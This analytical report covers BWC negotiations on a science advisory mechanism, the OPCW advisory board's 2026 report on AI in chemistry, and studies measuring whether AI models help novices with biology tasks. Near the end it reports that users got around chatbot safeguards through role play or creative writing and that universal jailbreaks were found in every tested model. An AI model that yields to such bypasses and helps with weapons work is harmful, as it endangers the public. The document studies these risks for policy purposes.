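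Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference, and that nobody had changed it. This is a fair reading of where the formal review belongs, but the article does not forbid States Parties to inform themselves between conferences. Iran wanted the committee's output to reach the conference only through the Review Group. Germany saw a practical problem, because the Review Group may already have met by the time the committee finishes its report.

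A small group led by Pakistan found the compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to States Parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This gave annual reports to those who wanted timely advice, while also giving Iran the route it wanted through the larger body. Germany's point about the order of meetings also applies to the annual reports.

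### Who the experts would be

The United States wants to remove all references to geographical and gender balance from the text on choosing experts. On 18 August it was the only country that refused to join a consensus on them. Most of the other countries that spoke favoured Niger's wording, under which the selection would reflect "equitable geographical representation". Niger wanted wording that required a result, and had objected that the older phrase, "with due reflection of", required only an effort.

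The argument concerns expertise as well as fairness. On 21 August, Uganda's delegate said that his country has many disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if people discussed issues affecting it without anyone from Uganda. Panama added that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. Spain, Cuba and others also objected to weakening the phrase "gender balance", which the United Nations has used for decades. Pakistan had offered a new compromise text that afternoon but did not ask delegations to agree to it.

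The experts' independence is also unsettled. Under the October draft, a member with a conflict of interest tells the mechanism's chair, who informs the other members and may ask that member to step aside. By August this had weakened to a provision that members "should" submit a statement to the support unit, and Germany noted that earlier language on the consequences had been dropped during the negotiations. Meyer repeatedly raised this gap and asked whether anyone would punish the expert or the government that nominated them.

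Delegations gave him several answers. Australia said a conflict of interest need not disqualify anyone, since the body could take steps to limit its effect. An adviser paid by an AI company could then serve on the committee but stay out of discussions of that company's models. The United Kingdom suggested the relevant chair should review the membership of anyone who made an incomplete or inaccurate statement. Peru wanted statements throughout a member's term, because conflicts can arise after appointment. Italy considered the risk to the reputations of the expert and the nominating state a significant safeguard in itself.

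Russia and India had warned that states could use accusations of bias for political ends. Poland's reply was the most useful because it drew on experience. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a stricter rule, which even invites members to report one another's possible conflicts of interest, and the Polish delegate had never seen a State Party abuse it. One delegate's recollection doesn't settle whether states would abuse such a rule, and India had cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a source of concern, but the OPCW's board has worked under its rule for years.

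### The link to cooperation

The science mechanism cannot go ahead without the cooperation mechanism. Many developing countries value Article X of the BWC, which promises them access to equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. CBW Events reports that some delegates think the two mechanisms need equal prominence. In August, negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. Under the October draft, the cooperation mechanism's steering group would also consult the science advisers about discoveries that could open new areas for joint projects.

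Disputes about money or trade can therefore delay the scientific advice. One dispute is over who may contribute to the cooperation fund. In August, the United States objected to contributions from donors that are not States Parties, while the Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute. The harder dispute is over export controls. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, but exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. CBW Events describes this as probably the most challenging issue before the Working Group, and one on which delegations have held their views for decades.

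On 20 August, India, which helped to lead the talks on export restrictions, said that delegations do not want to be seen giving way on one contentious issue before they know what they will get on the others. At the same meeting, Meyer reminded delegations that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" and predicted that some would reopen green text in December (United Nations, 2026).

### The position before the last session

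The amount of agreed text has grown quickly. CBW Events (2025) put it at about half of the draft at the close of the December 2025 session. The share of text that was green or yellow reached 75 per cent by the end of the February session and 93.5 per cent after the August session. These percentages measure the length of the text and don't account for its difficulty. Meyer compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. Delegations can also still object to yellow text. When Meyer tried to turn it green on 17 August, one delegation objected to the first paragraph.

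The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Five working days is very little time for the issues that remain, and smaller delegations cannot follow several parallel talks. But diplomats often make their final concessions only just before a deadline.

CBW Events reported before the August session that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, and named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The August record also shows objections from the United States, which was the only holdout on geographical and gender balance and the main objector on outside donors.

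Meyer has warned that if the 2027 conference merely starts a further process, States Parties might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, for agreed measures to take effect. He wants the Working Group to word its decisions so that the 2027 conference can implement at least some of them immediately.

A failure in December would probably be worse than a delay. Bencini warned on 21 August that the whole process "risks imploding" and that States Parties would be back where they were in 2021, because he did not expect them to repeat the effort. Some delegates have begun to wonder about using another forum. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious choice. The protocol could cover science advice that helps to investigate alleged use. It has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance a science mechanism against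 a cooperation mechanism.

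## What the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board has done on AI

The CWC's Scientific Advisory Board was studying AI while delegations in Geneva were still arguing about how to create a science body for the BWC. The Board's temporary working group on AI published a report of about 120 pages in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, a Google DeepMind specialist explained how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. But the report's discussion of chemical misuse cites no results from the misuse tests that AI companies and AI safety institutes run on general models. It relies mostly on reviews of the chemistry literature, along with a 2022 study of a drug-discovery model and a proposal for tests that software vendors might run.

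### How the board takes up a subject

The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in July 2024 that he had decided to create a temporary working group on AI. He can set up such a group himself, whereas a single State Party could block one under the draft BWC rules.

The OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) includes the AI group's terms of reference. Under these terms, the board considers the group's findings, and the Director-General receives its recommendations. He may put further questions to the group through the board. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describes the analysis as purely scientific and technical and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the States Parties. This division probably made it easier for experts from rival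 countries to agree, but it means the group has no say in whether anyone acts on its advice.

The Director-General also responds in writing to the board's report for each Review Conference. In 2023 the report and the response were both dated 22 February, so governments could read the scientists' advice alongside his view of it.

### From databases to a conference on AI

The board's interest in AI grew out of an interest in data. In its 2012 report for the CWC's Third Review Conference, it noted that scientists were sharing more data and that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. It discussed uses of AI at a 2017 workshop in Brazil on new technologies. Its 2018 report for the next Review Conference had a section on big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the board and OPCW staff continue to assess them. The board followed with a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry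 in June 2022, which covered drug discovery, automation and the planning of chemical syntheses.

By 2023 the board wanted the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely, for its opportunities as well as its risks. The Director-General replied that the spread of AI had been particularly striking. Ten outside experts, two of them members of the board, attended his April 2024 meeting on AI. In October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty. According to the OPCW report, it drew 190 participants from 46 States Parties, fewer than a quarter of the treaty's members. The two events also showed that some members have advanced AI and the data systems to support it, while others lack the expertise and the rules to protect sensitive data.

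### The working group and its task

The working group had 15 members from 14 States Parties. Three of the members were also on the board. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, is a board member who works for Accenture in Germany. The vice-chair, Hajar Mousannif, is a professor at Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco. Other members came from universities, the Austrian armed forces, the Korea Military Academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

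The group included employees of AI companies from the start. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on chemical synthesis and automation, whose chapter contains most of the report's material on misuse. Arthur Li of Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning syntheses, was also a member. These members know the tools well, but the group was assessing products that some members' employers make, and this is relevant when reading its advice on vendors. The whole group had to agree on the findings and recommendations, which limited any one member's influence.

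The terms of reference set six technical areas:

- planning chemical syntheses
- automated and remote production of chemicals
- curating and protecting data
- predicting the properties of chemicals and their spectra, the measured patterns by which chemists identify a substance
- combining data from several sensors
- simulation and training

The group divided these areas among four subgroups. Most of the areas concern the OPCW's own work at least as much as misuse, and none is about general chatbots. The group also had to consider wider questions, such as which red flags might reveal misuse of AI and which existing guardrails the OPCW could use. The terms call for a review of "current AI capabilities", which could have included the results of capability evaluations, but they do not mention these.

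The group's term ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. It held three full meetings, in the Netherlands in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and also met regularly online. The European Union and the United States gave money for its work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Members heard 26 presentations, 13 by invited experts, ten by members and three by OPCW staff. Members also used AI tools to help with their research.

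### Planning a synthesis

Chemists often plan a synthesis by starting from the molecule they want and working out which simpler ingredients could produce it, a method called retrosynthesis. Software trained on large databases of known reactions can now propose routes of several steps.

The group's main concern here is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists gain from solving problems and scaling up reactions. In the past, highly toxic chemicals were hard to produce illicitly because the work required this skill, as well as ingredients and equipment that were difficult to obtain. According to the OPCW report, planning software can now help find a route and choose reagents and conditions. The group concludes that such tools can lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and reduce the time it takes.

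Having a synthesis plan is still far from having made the chemical. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that the synthesis subgroup reviewed three publicly available tools and found that they typically point users to routes chemists have already published. New routes to complex molecules require more sophisticated software, and someone with deep expertise still has to judge whether a proposed route is feasible. The final report's chapter on synthesis omits these limits, although they matter for judging how much the tools would help a beginner.

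Several speakers gave reasons why plans fail. Stanisław Jastrzębski, whose company molecule.one also makes planning software, estimated at the April meeting that 30 to 50 per cent of reactions fail. He cited a paper from the drug company Merck that reported a 35 per cent failure rate for one type of reaction. If each step of a five-step synthesis independently had a 35 per cent chance of failing, all five would succeed at the first attempt only about 12 per cent of the time. An experienced chemist can often repair or replace a failed step, but a beginner with a printed route may not know what went wrong. At the same meeting, Matthew Gaunt, a chemist at the University of Cambridge, argued that truly predictive models of chemistry remain decades away.

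Some of these limits may not last. Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who works in Poland and South Korea, told the Shanghai meeting that software cannot learn chemistry from publications alone, because chemists mostly publish the reactions that worked. His group therefore combines AI with calculations from physics. In 2017 its software designed routes to several difficult drug compounds, and laboratory work then confirmed them. Grzybowski stressed that laboratory confirmation is essential.

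In Shanghai, Ning Xia of Chemical.AI showed that his company's software could generate ten routes to known chemical warfare agents, and 30 similar molecules, in 30 seconds. The demonstration came close to a company testing its own product for misuse, but it measured little besides speed. The OPCW summary does not record how many of the routes were new or would have worked, and the company has an interest in making its software look powerful. Xia acknowledged that such software performs well on syntheses of up to ten steps but struggles with longer ones.

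A presentation in September came closer to answering whether the routes work. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), Mariella Steinöcker presented a case study on the performance of AI-generated routes for precursors of newly scheduled chemicals. The synthesis subgroup considered her work relevant to anticipating routes that avoid the chemicals the OPCW already monitors. The group does not cite it in the final report's chapter on synthesis, so that chapter explains what the tools are for but includes very little about how often they are right.

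### Automated laboratories

The group distinguishes two kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments for customers who send it digital instructions, so the customer does not have to handle the materials. A RAND paper that the group cites identified 15 such organisations. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result.

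Someone who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule made without handling its ingredients or operating any equipment. Authorities have traditionally monitored purchases of chemicals and equipment, but this would then reveal only part of the activity. The group therefore stresses controls on the digital platforms, such as checks on who may use them and records of the jobs customers submit.

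Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, warned in April that better synthesis techniques could make it possible to produce warfare agents in amounts below what States Parties must currently declare. Her concern applies to governments with trained chemists as well as to amateurs, and a trial with novices would not address it.

It is less clear how soon any of this might happen. In April, the synthesis subgroup did not yet consider remote laboratories a reliable way to make chemicals. In September, its members agreed that automated synthesis was still largely confined to research and development. Because of cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up, making toxic chemicals still required a lot of human work and expertise, which the subgroup thought limited the immediate risk of misuse. In the final report, the group writes only that automated laboratories are most common in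 advanced research, and it puts more emphasis on where the technology is heading.

Two speakers provided some evidence that automation can replace skill. Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia, a member of the group, described an automated reactor that warned its user of problems such as an ingredient going in too fast. With its help, a first-year undergraduate carried out a complex synthesis. Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals presented a system that can guide non-experts through synthesis step by step. In the discussion, participants noted that designing the process still takes an expert. According to the OPCW summaries, neither speaker compared users with and without the system, so the examples do not measure uplift. They do suggest that testing a chatbot alone could understate what a person might achieve with a chatbot and good equipment.

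### Misuse without a mandate

Another subgroup looked at software that predicts the properties of chemicals, including their toxicity. The OPCW report cites a 2018 paper by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues on models that predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to toxic and harmless chemicals, averaged 87 per cent. Repeated animal tests gave the same result 81 per cent of the time. Drug companies use such predictions to discard dangerous compounds early, but others could use them to search for dangerous compounds.

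The subgroup also worried about attacks on the OPCW's means of detection. As inspectors and laboratories come to rely on AI to identify chemicals, an attacker might design a hazardous compound that the software would mistake for a harmless one. This problem would matter directly to the people who verify the treaty, but developers would not find it by testing whether a chatbot helps people make a weapon.

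The group acknowledges that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI". It still wants the OPCW to take part in international discussions of AI governance, particularly on chemical and biological risks, and suggests that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards. The OPCW therefore has no obvious basis for ordering a company to test a model or hand over results, but it could help write a standard that companies choose to meet.

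### The evidence about AI models

The best-known evidence of chemical misuse in the OPCW report comes from *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. They changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some with structures related to known chemical warfare agents. The study is convincing on one point, that people can adapt drug-discovery software to find poisons.

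The group also concludes from the study that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. This is plausible, but the group's account of the study describes no test of it and mentions neither less experienced users nor a comparison with other methods. The molecules were also only predictions. In June the synthesis subgroup had noted that AI generators typically produce large, "nebulous" sets of structures, and that only experiments can confirm the predicted properties. The subgroup had in mind analysts trying to foresee new threats, but somebody looking for a weapon would also have to sort through the candidates, though they would need only one that works, while the analyst has to worry about all of them.

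The group supports capability evaluations most clearly when it discusses *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, a 2025 paper by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues. The paper identifies dangerous abilities that biological AI tools might have and proposes "red-flag" tests for them. A model would raise a red flag if it could significantly help somebody cause harm on a very large scale. Developers would run the tests and, where appropriate, add safeguards.

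The working group thinks that vendors of chemical synthesis software could do something similar before releasing a product. It also suggests that vendors check users' identities and block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals. To adapt the tests to chemistry, somebody would have to decide which answers count as dangerous. A vendor could easily check a tool's output against the CWC's Schedules, but a test limited to those lists would miss new chemicals, which the treaty also covers.

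The red-flag proposal contains no results that treaty advisers could use as evidence. Even if vendors adopted it, the vendors would learn the results, and the group does not suggest that they share them with the OPCW. The 16 recommendations do not include red-flag tests. The closest is Recommendation 4, under which the OPCW would keep a list of vendors, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and promote "active governance approaches".

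Joana Iljazi, the Google DeepMind specialist, described three steps: working out the threats, testing models against "red lines", and adding measures to slow or disrupt misuse. She also discussed how to decide when a model's abilities would matter for chemical weapons. The only results in the OPCW summary of her talk come from general benchmarks. The leading models had passed expert-level baselines on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Scores on such tests are very indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

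In the discussion with her, several members worried that chatbots could help people make or buy chemical weapons, and participants gave examples of users who had got around safeguards by presenting a request as role play or creative writing. They also discussed whether current evaluations are good enough to identify evolving threats, and wanted countries to coordinate their safety benchmarks and red-teaming. The group therefore knew about company evaluations and had doubts about them almost a year before it published its report.

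The report mentions AI safety institutes mainly as background. The group cites the UK AI Security Institute's research and the Frontier Model Forum's concern that general models may make it easier to design chemical weapons. It also uses draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute for ways to spot risky users, not for test results. In September the subgroup on prediction went a little further, saying that the OPCW's contacts with developers of generative AI should align with the institutes' work. The recommendations do not mention the institutes by name.

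The group's task, which focused on chemistry software and the OPCW's own needs, is a likelier explanation for the missing evaluation results than a lack of contacts, since a Google DeepMind employee led one of its subgroups. The group's warning that people could use large language models to undermine the treaty is based on reasoning about what such models might do. The warning may well be right, but the report does not show how large the effect is or whether it is growing.

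### What the recommendations would allow

Half of the 16 recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The group wants AI to help with processing declarations, training inspectors and identifying chemicals. Roughly 90 States Parties submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Staff have to type these in by hand, and a declaration can run to more than 2,000 pages. Recommendations 15 and 16 are about helping States Parties build their own skills. The first six deal mainly with developments outside the OPCW.

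Evaluation results would most easily reach the OPCW through Recommendation 1, which asks it to keep monitoring AI. Staff could read published test results for this work, and an expert meeting could invite the people who produced them. But nobody would have to supply results, and the group sets no schedule for the monitoring. In April and June, the subgroup on prediction had suggested going further and creating a permanent AI unit under the board, but the final recommendations do not include one. Such a unit could have tracked results on the same tests from one generation of models to the next, which is hard to do through occasional meetings.

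The OPCW could do some testing of its own under recommendation 2, which deals with automated laboratories. The group wants periodic technical assessments and "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases". For example, staff might order a harmless compound from a cloud laboratory and record which checks the provider made and what traces the order left. Inspectors could not learn this from a chatbot test. However, most of the developers with whom the OPCW would stay in contact are not the companies that test general AI models for misuse.

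Recommendation 3 could cover contact with those companies and with AI safety institutes. In it, the group asks the OPCW to strengthen its links with outside organisations, including those that work on AI safety frameworks, in order to stay informed and identify areas that need attention. The OPCW could use such links to ask for briefings on new evaluations, though the group does not suggest any arrangement for sharing confidential results.

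Under recommendation 5, on partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers, most of the information would flow from the OPCW to its partners. The group wants developers to learn about the treaty, the risks of AI and the OPCW's work. This could still improve the evaluations. A developer who thinks of chemical weapons as a list of known agents may write test questions only about those, and someone from the OPCW could explain why that is too narrow. Advice at the design stage might be more useful to the board than a briefing on the results of a badly designed test.

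Recommendation 6 is meant to help national authorities recognise misuse as it happens. The OPCW would list warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms or anonymous connections used for sensitive requests. Evaluators could help, because red-teamers who imitate malicious users know what their own attempts looked like. But national authorities usually cannot see the queries made on a platform, though the company that operates it can, and software that runs on a user's own computer may leave no record with anyone else.

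False alarms would be another difficulty, since a toxicologist may ask many of the same questions as a poisoner. If a platform had 10,000 users, one of them malicious, and a warning sign wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones, the authorities would have to investigate about 100 innocent people to find, at best, one real case. The group proposes workshops with experts from States Parties to develop the list of signs. These workshops would also need to test the signs on ordinary users.

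Recommendation 14 would produce evidence more directly useful to the treaty than any of the others. The group suggests that the OPCW use AI to explore chemicals similar to known warfare agents and to look for ways of making such agents from ingredients that are not in the Schedules. In effect, the OPCW would be evaluating the software's abilities while looking for gaps in its own monitoring. If a widely available tool found a feasible route that avoided every scheduled ingredient, States Parties would have a more specific reason to consider monitoring another chemical than an uplift percentage from a company's trial could give them.

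The limits that the synthesis subgroup identified in June apply here too. Retrosynthesis software needs a known target, so it can reveal new routes to a suspected agent but not which unknown chemical somebody might choose. Experts would have to check whether the proposed routes were realistic. Publishing the results would also be dangerous, because a list of gaps in monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. The OPCW at least has a confidentiality policy and a computer system isolated from outside networks, whereas the draft BWC mechanism provides for neither.

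Any of this would require staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Without them, even regular briefings from AI companies would be hard to use. Under recommendation 10, the OPCW would hire AI specialists, who could read a company's evaluation critically. Hotchkiss and Mousannif add that hiring them would make the organisation less dependent on outsiders.

The group's mandate ended on 31 December 2025. Under the group's terms of reference, the board and the Director-General then review its work and decide whether it should continue and whether to revise its task. The group's meeting summaries were due to go to the board at its fortieth session, scheduled for 5–8 May 2026. A new mandate would be the simplest way to bring evaluations into the board's work, because it could explicitly include them. If the group does not continue, following AI will fall to OPCW staff and to any expert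 meetings or focus groups that result from recommendation 1.

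## What evaluations of chemical and biological capability have found

The OPCW's AI working group had almost no test results for general AI models when it finished its report. An adviser taking up the subject in December 2026 would have much more to read, nearly all of it about biology. The results are hard to reconcile. AI models outscore specialists on written questions, and novices who use them do far better at biology tasks on a computer, but a large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from using them. Companies have begun to treat their newest models as able to help people make weapons, partly because of test results and partly as a precaution.

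### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, one OpenAI model did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, so Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that summer to find out. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio were among its funders.

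Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning their group.

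The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA, and together served as a harmless model of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

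The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team changed one success threshold after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). If the models made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put four or more of them in the AI group about three times in four.

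Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80 per cent and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

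Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five, so a few people who start well can raise the figures for every later step. Still, the pattern is consistent with chatbots helping beginners to start the tasks, even if they did not help them finish.

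### What the interval allows an adviser to say

So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is a very imprecise estimate of any effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's 6.6 per cent as the baseline, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

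The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.)

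If 20 in every 100 novices would succeed at some task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI. The interval runs from about 15 to about 52, and the low end would mean that the chatbots made novices less likely to succeed.

An adviser therefore cannot cite the trial as proof that chatbots do or do not help novices in the laboratory. The adviser can say that some benefit is more likely than not, since the researchers put the probability of a ratio above 1 at 85.5 per cent. The upper limit is also evidence against any claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

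The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance. The estimate is also for a single typical task. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The interval also does not account for differences between the trial and real conditions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a weapon-maker would, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. But participants had eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, whereas a determined person could take longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

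Brent and McKelvey (2025), both writing for RAND, had already argued something more alarming in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which was that models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial does not refute them, because it measured what an average beginner achieved and their claim was about motivated users. But they argued from examples without a comparison group, so they could not show how much of the same guidance a motivated user would have found elsewhere.

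### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's result has two obvious possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge that nobody can pick up from text, or the models may have given bad advice. The difference matters for forecasts because the next model could give better advice, whereas a lack of practical skill would limit a novice however good the model became.

Hong and colleagues found some support for both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see techniques demonstrated. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

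*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the participants' conversations with the models. It concentrates on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This first step needs no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, so poor laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Twenty-nine people had a plan that could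 have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage therefore rises from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to as much as 41 per cent (12 of 29). The higher figure is an upper estimate because, as the analysts acknowledge, people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been less careful at the bench and could have failed there even with the right pieces. The counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people without AI made the same mistakes less often. They still weaken the argument that manual skill will protect against misuse however the models change.

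Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems reasonable, since better advice would remove an obstacle that stopped 31 people. Only another trial could show how many of them would then have succeeded at the bench. The existing trial was careful, but it tested models that are now more than a year old, and advisers have good reason to think it understates what current models can do.

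### Computer tasks and written plans

The benefit to novices is much larger and easier to detect when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts who had used the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

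A score can be much higher than the one it is compared with and still be low. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving problems in experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts of the test they took, while novices with AI scored 28 per cent. Recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help.

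Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, apparently because the novices did not know what to ask or did not recognise a good answer. If so, a benchmark score for the model alone overstates what a beginner would achieve with it today, though the gap could close as people get used to chatbots or as chatbots depend less on skilful questions.

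The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus, using either AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the share of people who succeeded was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which correspond to a success rate of 54 per cent, 2.7 times as high. AISI gives the odds ratio but not the two percentages behind it, so a reader cannot make this conversion for the real groups.

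All the ratios in the table compare people who had AI models with people who had only the internet.

| Study | What participants did | What the ratio compares | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | Share who completed all three | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task, estimated afterwards from all five | Chance of success | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
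| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer tasks | Accuracy | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| AISI | A written laboratory protocol | Odds that it was feasible | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the exact differences between their ratios are not meaningful. But both intervals for laboratory work include 1, the value for no effect, while both intervals for computer tasks are well above 1. The simplest explanation is that a good answer is enough to complete a computer task, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out. The transcripts show that this explanation is incomplete, because many participants in the laboratory trial failed at a step they could have completed on a computer.

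### The UK institute's other findings

AISI's report is the fullest public account from a government tester. It came out on 18 December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October of that year. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The public version gives selected and combined results, and AISI says it did not design the report to compare particular models or developers. AISI also withholds details of its most dangerous test tasks.

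To test general knowledge, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry. Specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60 per cent higher. In biology, that is a score of about 61 per cent, so the models still missed many of the marks.

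A separate group of questions covered troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed. Every leading model that AISI tested now outscores the experts on these, the best by almost 90 per cent. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions based on photographs, such as those of laboratory equipment or of bacteria growing in a dish. A beginner who cannot describe a problem in words could send a picture instead. In Active Site's trial, however, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image.

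AISI scores model-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. Other AI models do the scoring, which allows AISI to assess large numbers of protocols, but their scores may be unreliable. The institute tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

AISI also found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a design from online databases but struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. Participants in Active Site's trial ran into similar errors. Because two separate teams found the models of 2025 unreliable at designing DNA, an adviser can be more confident in that finding than if only one had.

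AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with an AI model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These findings would be important if outsiders could examine them, but the report gives no success rates for the studies and no comparison with people who lacked AI. Heavier users might also have been more persistent, which helps in a laboratory with or without AI. Hong and colleagues looked for a relationship between heavier use and success in their cell-growing task and did not find one.

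A model's knowledge matters less if users cannot get it to answer. In every system it has tested, AISI found at least one universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden request. Getting past safeguards now takes more work, though. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the first one's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that 89.6 per cent of their participants had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse despite the safeguards.

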